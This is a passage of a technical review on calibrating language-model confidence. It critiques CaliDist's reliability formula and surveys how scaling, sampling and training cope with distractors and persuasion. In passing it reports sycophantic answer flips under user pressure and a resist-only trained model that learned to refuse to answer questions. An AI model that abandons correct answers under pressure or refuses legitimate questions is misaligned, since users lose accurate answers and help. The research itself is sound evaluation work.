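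3. The model answers again with each distractor in turn, and the program records each new answer and its confidence p′.
4. Two formulas measure how much the answers and the confidence changed.
5. A third formula combines them into a reliability score, which determines how much of the original confidence remains.

The answer itself never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

The distractors come in three styles. An assertion attributes the rejected label to a source, as in "An expert says that the answer is (b)", with the opening chosen at random from twelve phrases. A probe is a question, "Do you think the answer could be (b)?" Sample corruption alters the original question, for instance by adding "This should be the most likely answer" to a wrong option.

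With k distractors, prediction instability μ and confidence instability δ are

$$\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[\text{answer}_j\neq\text{first answer}]\;p'_j,\qquad \delta=\Bigl|\,p-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p'_j\Bigr|.$$

So μ counts the flips, giving more weight to confident ones, and δ measures how far the average confidence moved in either direction. The raw reliability score is

$$r=\frac{1-\mu}{\delta+\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=10^{-10}.$$

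The small number ε only prevents division by zero. The method then rescales r so that the lowest score among 200 labelled validation questions becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10, and it clips later scores that fall outside this range. Finally, a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) turns the rescaled score λ into a factor between 0 and 1, and the corrected confidence is

$$c'=\frac{p}{1+e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)}}.$$

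Jawad and Caragea choose α and β by trying 100 values of each and keeping the pair with the lowest Brier score on the validation questions. The curve is the same as in Platt scaling, but its input is the model's reaction to distractors rather than its confidence.

The paper gives an example it calls overconfident but unstable. The model's first confidence is 0.90, and every distractor flips the answer, each time with a confidence of 0.95. This gives μ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, so r = 0.05/0.05 = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, and without the rescaling, the factor is 0.27, which lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.24. That seems about right for an answer that changed with every distractor.

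### A small change that reverses the verdict

Now let the model be slightly less sure of its new answers, at 0.90 instead of 0.95.

| Reaction to the distractors (first confidence 0.90) | μ | δ | Raw reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flips, with confidence 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Always flips, with confidence 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Never flips, but confidence falls to 0.85 | 0 | 0.05 | 20 |
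| Never flips, and confidence stays at 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 10,000,000,000 |

The formula scores the answer that flipped every time as fifty million times as reliable as one that never flipped but lost a little confidence. It divides by δ, so any answer with a δ near zero gets an enormous score, however often the answer changed. δ doesn't have to be exactly zero for this to happen. With μ at 0.90, the unstable answer scores above 20 whenever δ is below 0.005.

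δ compares the model's confidence in its first answer with its confidence in the answer it gives afterwards, even if that answer is different. So δ can be 0 even when confidence in the first answer has fallen sharply.

Rescaling makes matters worse. If one answer in the validation set has the maximum score of 10 billion, that score becomes 10, and all the others shrink by the same factor. The answer that always flipped gets a rescaled score of 1, and the one that never flipped but lost 0.05 gets 0.00000002. Because β is positive, the answer that always flipped keeps more of its confidence than the one that never flipped. Nearly all other answers have rescaled scores so close to 0 that the correction multiplies their confidence by the same sigmoid factor.

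The published algorithm has no upper limit on the raw score. It clips only scores outside the validation range, so it doesn't clip an extreme score in the validation set. The released code may handle such cases differently, so anyone using the method should check the code for a limit before trusting the scores.

One easy repair is to measure confidence in the *original* answer after every distractor. With only two options, the answer that always flips at 0.90 would then have a δ of 0.80 and a raw score of 0.125, well below the stable answer's 20. Another is to keep δ as it is and raise ε to 0.1, which gives the flipping answer a score of 1.0 and the stable answer 6.7.

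How often this happens depends on the source of the confidence. Token probabilities rarely match to many decimal places unless they are very close to 1. Stated confidences are usually round numbers, so a model could easily give 90% every time.

When Qwen3-8B stated its confidence on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, all three distractor styles led to the same ECE (0.0352) and Brier score (0.1598). Such a match would be unlikely if the correction depended much on how the model reacted to the distractors. Scaling nearly every answer's confidence by the same factor would explain it, though something else in the fitting could too.

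### It can only lower confidence

CaliDist's factor is always below 1, so it can't help an underconfident model. Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to show this on HellaSwag, where the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.226 both before and after the correction, with every distractor style. The token-probability results suggest that Gemini got about 90% of these questions right. If its accuracy was similar when it stated its confidence, overconfidence could account for at most 0.10 of the ECE. Most of the error must then have come from confidence that was too low, which the fitted sigmoid could at best leave unchanged.

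### How much of the gain comes from the distractors?

Jawad and Caragea tested four small open models and two commercial ones, all from 2024 and 2025, on up to seven classification datasets with 1,000 test questions each. The table gives the open models' average results with token probabilities and assertion-style distractors.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CaliDist | Brier, uncorrected | Brier, temperature scaling | Brier, CaliDist |
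|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.152 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.180 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.162 | 0.081 | 0.043 | 0.211 | 0.188 | 0.181 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.263 | 0.241 | 0.038 | 0.265 | 0.250 | 0.176 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.351 | 0.324 | 0.046 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 0.210 |

For Llama, CaliDist has a clearly lower ECE than temperature scaling (0.041 to 0.045, depending on the style), but the Brier scores are almost equal. On algebra problems, CaliDist's ECE was 0.020, compared with 0.087 for temperature scaling, but its Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.177 compared with 0.171. Its confidence was closer to the accuracy in each bin but slightly worse over individual answers. The improvement is modest given that CaliDist runs the model several more times per question.

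The advantage for Qwen and Gemma looks much bigger, but temperature scaling was probably not fitted properly for these models. Raising the temperature lowers a model's mean confidence from near 1 towards an equal split between the options, so at some temperature it must match the model's accuracy, provided that the model does better than guessing. A fit that leaves an average ECE of 0.241 has probably missed that temperature, perhaps because the search stopped too early or covered too narrow a range.

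A constant confidence is a better baseline. Qwen's uncorrected ECE and Brier score are nearly equal on each dataset, as expected when confidence is always close to 1, because both scores are then close to the error rate. We can therefore estimate its accuracy a as 1 minus the ECE. If every answer had a confidence of a, the Brier score would be a(1 − a).

| Dataset | Uncorrected Brier score | Constant confidence (estimate) | CaliDist, assertions |
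|---|---|---|---|
| MSciNLI (how two scientific sentences relate) | 0.386 | 0.237 | 0.228 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.299 | 0.207 | 0.214 |
| Twitter PPDB (paraphrases) | 0.397 | 0.239 | 0.219 |
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.185 |
| HellaSwag (likely endings) | 0.184 | 0.148 | 0.150 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.169 | 0.137 | 0.125 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.127 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
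| Average | 0.265 | 0.184 | 0.176 |

The constant achieves about 0.081 of the average improvement of 0.089, and on three of the seven datasets it does at least as well as CaliDist. The part of the improvement that a constant can achieve can't be evidence that behaviour under distraction is a good signal. When Jawad and Caragea replaced the fitted α and β with default values of 0 and 1, ECE was much higher, although the model's reactions to the distractors were the same. Much of the drop in ECE therefore evidently depends on the labelled examples.

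The better evidence for the method is AUROC, which a constant factor can't change.

| Qwen3-8B, AUROC | Uncorrected | Agreement among 15 samples | CaliDist, assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSciNLI | 0.638 | 0.527 | 0.683 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.776 |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.606 | 0.534 | 0.707 |
| Twitter PPDB | 0.541 | 0.521 | 0.640 |

The average rises from 0.62 to 0.70, so the reactions do help to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the difference is large enough to notice when discarding doubtful answers. The method would be expected to work on a model like Qwen, whose original confidence was near 1 almost everywhere and left a lot of room for improvement. The paper gives these figures only for Qwen on four datasets, so it isn't clear whether Llama, whose Brier score barely improved, gained a similar amount.

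### Comparisons on unequal terms

Jawad and Caragea also report that CaliDist beats three methods based on 15 repeated samples, whose average ECEs for Llama were between 0.187 and 0.253. But CaliDist used 200 labelled questions for each dataset, and the sampling methods used none. Platt scaling on the same questions could have removed most of the sampling methods' overconfidence too, so the gap in ECE doesn't show that distractors are more informative than sampling.

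Platt scaling wouldn't change the gap in AUROC, so that gap is harder to dismiss. Agreement did badly because Qwen gave the same label nearly every time, which left the answers tied at a confidence near 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured a higher AUROC for agreement, 0.785, with the same model on open trivia questions, where it can produce many different answers.

Two calibration methods did use the same 200 questions. Vector scaling adjusts the score of each label separately, and isotonic regression fits a rising step curve to the confidence. On the paraphrase data, their ECEs for Llama were 0.037 and 0.043, compared with 0.025 for CaliDist with assertions. But the paper's main results list CaliDist's ECE as 0.070 for what appears to be the same combination of model, data and distractor style, which would make it worse than both methods.

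The comparison with SPUQ also contains errors. It lists identical SPUQ scores for Llama and Qwen on the algebra problems (an ECE of 0.119 and a Brier score of 0.296). The CaliDist scores it gives for Qwen on that dataset are Qwen's averages over all seven datasets. CaliDist may well be better than SPUQ on these tasks, but these figures need correcting before anyone relies on them.

CaliDist takes fewer runs than sampling when it uses one distractor per rejected label. A question with four options then takes four runs, including the original one, instead of 15, and a question with ten options takes ten. However, the main results for assertions use two distractors per label, which can improve calibration. On MSciNLI, Llama's ECE was 0.080 with one per label and 0.058 with two.

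### Little help for stated confidence in commercial models

A method that needs only the model's words would be especially useful to the many users who can't see token probabilities. CaliDist improved the calibration of stated confidence in the two larger open models. Llama's average ECE fell from 0.180 to about 0.10, and Qwen's fell from 0.148 to between 0.063 and 0.080, depending on the style.

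The correction did not always lower ECE, although the paper claims a lower ECE than uncorrected stated confidence "in every single setting". Qwen's ECE on HellaSwag rose from 0.032 to 0.035 with all three styles, and Llama's ECE on the algebra problems rose with two of them, though these increases are tiny. A more serious problem is that Llama's Brier score on HellaSwag worsened from 0.211 to 0.235, even though its ECE improved from 0.116 to about 0.091.

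In the commercial models, the correction had almost no effect on stated confidence.

| Model and source of confidence | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, CaliDist (range over styles) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, token probabilities | 0.206 | 0.028 to 0.041 |
| GPT-4o-mini, stated | 0.119 | 0.109 to 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, token probabilities | 0.175 | 0.043 to 0.051 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, stated | 0.127 | 0.123 to 0.130 |

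These are averages over three datasets. The large gains require token probabilities. Someone who has those could also try a simpler correction, such as Platt scaling, which the paper doesn't test on these two models.

The worked examples in the prompt may also have affected the confidence the models stated. Jawad and Caragea gave the reasoning steps in those examples random confidence values, so a model might have learned that the values don't have to mean much.

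In a separate test on legal contracts, CaliDist reduced the ECE of Llama's stated confidence from 0.298 to 0.046. Jawad and Caragea argue that this lets software identify answers it should reject. A low ECE doesn't establish that software can do this, and they report no AUROC for the contracts.

### Arithmetic without a list of options

Open-ended questions have no rejected labels to suggest, so for the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, Jawad and Caragea wrote assertions containing irrelevant numbers about as large as the model's first answer.

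| Method | Llama ECE | Llama Brier | Qwen ECE | Qwen Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.061 | 0.078 | 0.070 | 0.069 |
| Entropy of the samples | 0.211 | 0.167 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Gap between the two most common answers | 0.132 | 0.117 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| CaliDist | 0.055 | 0.141 | 0.043 | 0.072 |

Jawad and Caragea emphasise the ECE, on which CaliDist is best for both models. By Brier score, plain agreement is far better than CaliDist for Llama, and all three sampling methods are slightly better for Qwen, even though none of them used labelled data. Part of their advantage may come from taking the most common answer, which is right more often than a single attempt. But CaliDist's Brier score for Llama, 0.141, is also no better than the score of about 0.139 that a constant confidence would have given. For Llama, the reactions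 to irrelevant numbers appear to have added nothing useful beyond a general reduction in confidence. For Qwen, CaliDist did better than a constant confidence, which would have scored about 0.094.

### Warned models and clean questions

The assertion and probe prompts prepare the model for distractors. Every worked example includes its own misleading hint and a sample answer that gives the right option without using the hint. The prompts also include an instruction for the model to rely on its own reasoning. Shi and colleagues had found in their arithmetic tests that both instructions and worked examples with distractors made models less distractible.

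The flips that remain may be good evidence of shaky answers, perhaps better than flips under heavier pressure. But they don't measure how easily a user or a web page would change the same model's answers in ordinary use. The clean prompt also has no hints in its examples, so the two prompts differ by more than the one suggestion, and some of the change in confidence may come from the other differences in wording.

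The calibration scores also come entirely from clean questions. CaliDist uses distractors to work out a correction, then applies it to the confidence in the answer the model gave without them. A low ECE therefore doesn't show whether the corrected confidence would be reliable if the input already included a false passage.

Suppose a retrieved document states that the Seine is the longest river in France, and the model answers "Seine" with a confidence of 0.95. CaliDist would then suggest the Loire. If the model repeats "Seine" at 0.95, it gets the highest possible reliability score and keeps nearly all of its confidence in a wrong answer. If the suggestion sways the model instead, CaliDist would lower its confidence, as intended. Jawad and Caragea don't test inputs like this, and they also fitted α and β on clean questions. They leave larger models to future work, including the possibility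 that such models resist the distractors too well for their reactions to be useful.

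## Do calibration methods make models more or less resistant to distraction?

Most calibration methods make models neither more nor less resistant to distraction. Like *CaliDist*, they adjust the confidence score after the model has chosen its answer, so a false passage changes just as many answers as before. Training can change the answers, but some training to resist persuasion has made models reject true corrections along with false claims.

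### Temperature scaling leaves every flip in place

Temperature scaling never changes which option is most probable, so it can't restore an answer that a distractor has changed. If a distractor raises the Seine's score above the Loire's, a model that picks the most probable option answers "Seine" at any temperature.

How much temperature scaling improves confidence depends on the questions used to fit the temperature. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and on clean questions its choice always leads by 2.0 logits. That margin gives a confidence of 0.88, but the model is right only 80% of the time. The log-odds of 0.80 are 1.39, so a temperature of 2.0/1.39, or 1.44, corrects the mismatch. Now suppose a distractor lowers the margin to 1.5 and the accuracy to 50%.

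| Input | Accuracy | Unscaled confidence | Temperature 1.44, from clean questions | Temperature 2.49, from an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| With distractor | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Fitting the calibration method on clean questions makes the model perfectly calibrated on them. But on questions with the distractor, it only reduces the model's overconfidence from 0.32 to 0.24.

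Fitting with the usual log loss on an equal mix of clean questions and questions with distracting context makes the model underconfident by 0.11 on the clean questions and leaves it overconfident by 0.15 on the others. The pooled ECE would be only about 0.02, because the two errors nearly cancel.

No single temperature works for both rows. Lowering 0.82 to 0.50 would take an infinite temperature. With two options, confidence in the chosen one can't go below 0.50, so if the distractor had cut accuracy to 30%, some overconfidence would remain at every temperature. Platt scaling has a second parameter and could match both rows, but only because the two margins in this example never overlap, whereas on real questions they do.

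Scaling can still help software that accepts answers at or above a fixed confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the software accepts the distracted answers before scaling but rejects them after scaling at a temperature of 1.44. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would have the same effect without scaling.

Matrix scaling, a more flexible relative of temperature scaling, can change the model's top answer because it mixes the options' scores. Neither method has a term for the distractor. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* reports that after Qwen3-8B was rewarded for giving planted wrong answers, matrix scaling reduced its calibration error but did not eliminate it.

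### Steadier confidence with no new information

Post-hoc calibration can make confidence look more robust just by narrowing its range. Xia and colleagues measured the probability of the whole answer before and after Platt scaling on science exam questions (SciQ) and on PopQA, and averaged the results over their models.

| Data and method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
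| SciQ, unscaled | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| SciQ, Platt scaling | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| PopQA, unscaled | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| PopQA, Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Robustness is now almost perfect on both datasets, and sensitivity is almost gone. ECE improved on PopQA and got slightly worse on SciQ.

A very simple model explains nearly all of the change. Suppose the correction pulls every confidence c towards some middle value m and keeps only a share k of the distance:

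$$c'=m+k\,(c-m)$$

The standard deviations and differences behind the three measures then all shrink by the factor k, and so do sensitivity and the distances of robustness and stability from 1. With k = 0.2, the unscaled PopQA figures become 0.99, 0.99 and 0.04, the same as the measured values. For SciQ, the same k predicts 0.99, 0.98 and 0.03, and the measured values are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.04. Platt scaling follows a curve rather than a straight line, but the linear approximation closely fits these results.

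So scaling reduces the confidence's response to harmless rewording and to a different answer by the same proportion. AUROC doesn't change because scaling preserves the order of the confidence scores. A developer who compared methods by robustness alone would prefer the scaled version, even though scaling adds no information. Scaling can also make a monitoring program miss a drop in confidence. If the program raises an alarm when confidence drops by 0.15, a drop of 0.20 triggers it before scaling but not after, when the same drop is only 0.04.

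Calibration can also make a model look much less robust. If an irrelevant sentence lowers a very overconfident model's margin from 6 to 4, its confidence falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. At a temperature of 3, the same drop in margin lowers its confidence from 0.88 to 0.79. Robustness scores are therefore only comparable between methods that spread their confidences over a similar range.

### Every sample reads the same sentence

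As with suggested answers, agreement among samples can't reveal the effect of a false passage, because every sample comes from the same misleading prompt. If the passage about the Seine makes the model answer "Seine" 90% of the time, taking more samples only gives a more precise estimate of that 90%.

Liu and colleagues tried a related method on a mix of good and bad passages. They asked each question three times and averaged the confidence that the model stated for its most common answer. Across four models, average ECE fell only from 0.405 to 0.395. Contradictory passages can lead the model to give different answers across samples, and this lower agreement is a sign that the answer may be wrong. That sign is missing when the only passage with an answer is false.

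One possible fix is to leave out a different passage for each sample. If the model stops answering "Seine" whenever one particular passage is missing, the agreement depends on that passage.

### Corrections meet inputs they were not fitted on

This weakness is older than today's language models. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, cites Ovadia and colleagues (2019) for the finding that calibration commonly gets worse when inputs change. It also explains that giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones can get around the problem only if the chance of each outcome stays the same for a given input. When a correction's only input is the confidence score, adding a false passage breaks this condition, because an answer with a confidence of 0.8 becomes less likely to be right.

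*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested image classifiers and found that post-hoc calibration helped with mildly corrupted images, helped much less as the corruption increased, and sometimes made calibration worse.

Temperature scaling fitted on clean questions can worsen overconfidence on questions with distractors if the model starts out underconfident. Suppose a logit margin of 1.0 gives a confidence of 0.73 on clean questions, and the model answers 80% of them correctly. The fitted temperature is 0.72, which raises confidence. If a distractor then lowers the margin to 0.8 and accuracy to 50%, confidence is 0.69 without scaling and 0.75 with it.

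Language models show similar failures. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested corrections on languages and subjects not used to fit them. Its best method lowered calibration error across languages from 0.14 to 0.08. But a variant that used token probabilities did well on familiar data and worse than the raw token probabilities when it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another. The paper suggests that the relationship between token probability and agreement differs between datasets.

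A change of language is not a distractor, though. The closest test of distraction is in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, by Zhang and colleagues, who measured calibration before and after a persuasive message from the user. The figures below are ECEs averaged over three 2024 models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B) and three question sets.

| Confidence method | First answer | After a persuasive message |
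|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.173 | 0.281 |
| Platt scaling | 0.161 | 0.226 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.295 | 0.403 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.256 | 0.293 |
| MTCal | 0.058 | 0.045 |

Platt scaling reduced calibration error somewhat after the message, but the remaining error was still larger than that of the unscaled token probabilities before the message. For Llama on TriviaQA, Platt scaling made no difference, and the ECE was 0.264 with or without it. Among the uncorrected methods, agreement worsened the least, but it was already badly calibrated before the message.

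Zhang and colleagues propose MTCal, which trains a small neural network to estimate confidence from the language model's internal activity. The target for each answer is the accuracy of answers with similar confidence *in the same turn*, so errors before and after persuasion can't cancel. Unlike Platt scaling, the network also has access to the model's processing of the persuasive message.

The gain in separating right answers from wrong ones is probably modest. For Llama on TriviaQA, ECE measured after persuasion fell from 0.264 to 0.023, but the reported Brier score fell only from 0.222 to 0.200.

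MTCal by itself doesn't prevent flips either. To reduce them, Zhang and colleagues use a method called ConfChat, which scores candidate words partly by probability and partly by MTCal's confidence, and also considers candidates from the first turn. They report better accuracy in persuasive conversations. A calibration method can reduce flips in this way, but only because another method uses its confidence to choose the answer.

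### Rewarding a model for calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more likely. Their reward is the one that Xuan and colleagues later modified for search tools: one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states exactly p, the expected reward is

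$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability, so in theory calibration doesn't reduce accuracy. But the incentive to be right is weak on hard questions. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under a reward for correctness alone. This may partly explain why accuracy fell so far in the search experiment, which used the same reward.

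Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. Two, one or none of the paragraphs were relevant, and the rest were distractors.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on six other datasets | AUROC on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
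| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy didn't drop this time, and both ECE and AUROC improved a lot. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so the prompt alone can't explain the improvement.

This is good evidence that a model can learn calibrated confidence among irrelevant paragraphs, even when some evidence is missing. It isn't evidence that the model resists distraction, because Damani and colleagues didn't compare the same questions with and without the distractors. Their main experiments also don't include false passages or user pushback.

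Training on genuine passages might even make false ones more dangerous. Suppose that answers taken from a passage are right 90% of the time in training, so the model scores best by stating 90% confidence in them. If half of such answers are wrong when people use the model, it will still state 90%. Liu and colleagues did include false passages in their fine-tuning, but always alongside a true one.

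### Training a model to resist persuasion

Training against persuasion directly targets a model's tendency to change its answer. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), two small models debated trivia questions, generating several alternative replies at each turn. The researchers scored each reply by how many right answers it led to, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. "Resist-only" training used cases where the model should have kept its answer, and balanced training added cases where it should have accepted a correction.

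In one half of the test, the model's side of the conversation contained the right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the roles were reversed.

| Model | Training | Right despite false persuasion | Right after a valid correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| | Resist-only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
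| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| | Resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| | Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training made the two smaller models much harder to mislead, but they accepted only about a third as many valid corrections as before. The 70-billion-parameter model's result looks even worse, but it is less clear evidence of stubbornness because the model didn't become more resistant, its results varied widely between training runs, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that in some runs it had learned to refuse to answer questions.

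Another of their tests shows that a small drop in accuracy can hide low accuracy overall. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only model's accuracy fell only from 43.9% to 43.5%, but it was already far below the untrained model's before the question. With balanced training, accuracy was 73.2% before the question and 73.4% after it.

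Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined whether the balanced 8B model changed its answer. The probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted its decision about 96% of the time. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Better probabilities should therefore lead to better decisions about when to change an answer, but the model will still accept a false answer that it finds plausible.

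Later studies often don't measure whether models accept corrections. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports that its fine-tuning improved resistance with little loss of baseline accuracy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trained models on questions in which the user prefers a wrong option, then checked for harm from the training by measuring accuracy on unmodified exam questions. Nobody corrects the model in those questions, so a model that never accepts corrections could still score perfectly. Xu and colleagues also didn't measure acceptance of corrections when they trained a model to keep newly learned facts.

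Even instructing a model to avoid sycophancy can make it overcorrect. When *SWAY* (2026) tested such an instruction, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus became more likely to disagree with the user, while Llama became more likely to agree.

### How much of the trade-off is avoidable?

The trade-off for confidence comes largely from applying one correction to every input. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, so its confidence looks well calibrated on average.

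The same thing happens with distractors. The model in the earlier example always has a confidence of 0.80, but it is right 80% of the time on clean inputs and 50% of the time with a false passage. If the two kinds of input are equally common, the best single value is 0.65, which is off by 0.15 for both. Separate corrections give 0.80 and 0.50, which removes both errors. Confidence then falls when the passage is false and doesn't need to change for any other reason.

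This requires a detector that can recognise false passages. If the detector correctly classifies 80% of clean inputs and 80% of those with false passages, the best confidence is 0.74 for inputs it passes as clean and 0.56 for those it flags. On average, the model is still underconfident by about 0.10 on inputs that are actually clean and overconfident by the same amount on those with false passages. With a detector that is right 95% of the time, the error falls to about 0.03. MTCal's task was easier in this respect because the turn number in a conversation is always known.

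Detecting whether any passage answers the question may be easier than detecting whether a passage is false. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration was worse with ten unhelpful passages and no helpful one. Replacing one of the ten with a helpful passage made the model very well calibrated, and adding ten more unhelpful passages made no significant difference. A correction might therefore work better if it were based on whether any passage answers the question rather than on the number of unhelpful passages.

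Separate treatment also helps with the answers themselves. Balanced training improved both halves of the test for the two Llama models, so resisting and accepting persuasion are not strictly opposed. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin and Fox (2026) split the training reward into five parts, including one for resisting pressure and another for following the context provided. This reduced a form of sycophancy that wasn't included in the training by up to 17 points.

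*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) needs no training. It has the model identify which words in the input are pressure and which are information, then reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. When a user's wrong claim conflicted with contextual information that should have changed the answer, models updated correctly 13.2 percentage points more often than with the best prompt. But both methods favour the claims in the context, so they could make a false passage more persuasive.

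Part of the trade-off will remain, because a true correction and a false one can look exactly alike. "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" contains no evidence at all. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, put this challenge to small open models after multiple-choice questions and varied how long their replies could be. If a is the accuracy beforehand, c the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

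$$(1-a)\,c-a\,k.$$

When limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. When limited to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Switching at random among the other three options would correct at most a third of wrong answers on average. Some of the apparent conflict between resistance and correction therefore comes from cutting the model's reasoning short.

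Lee also tried to suppress the flips by adding a fixed adjustment to Qwen3-4B's internal activity. In a test without reasoning, this cut the share of abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, leaving accuracy unchanged. Applying the adjustment only when the first answer was right would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points, given perfect knowledge of which answers were right. With an estimate that had an AUROC of 0.81, about as good as the better confidence methods achieve, the gain was at most 0.4 points.
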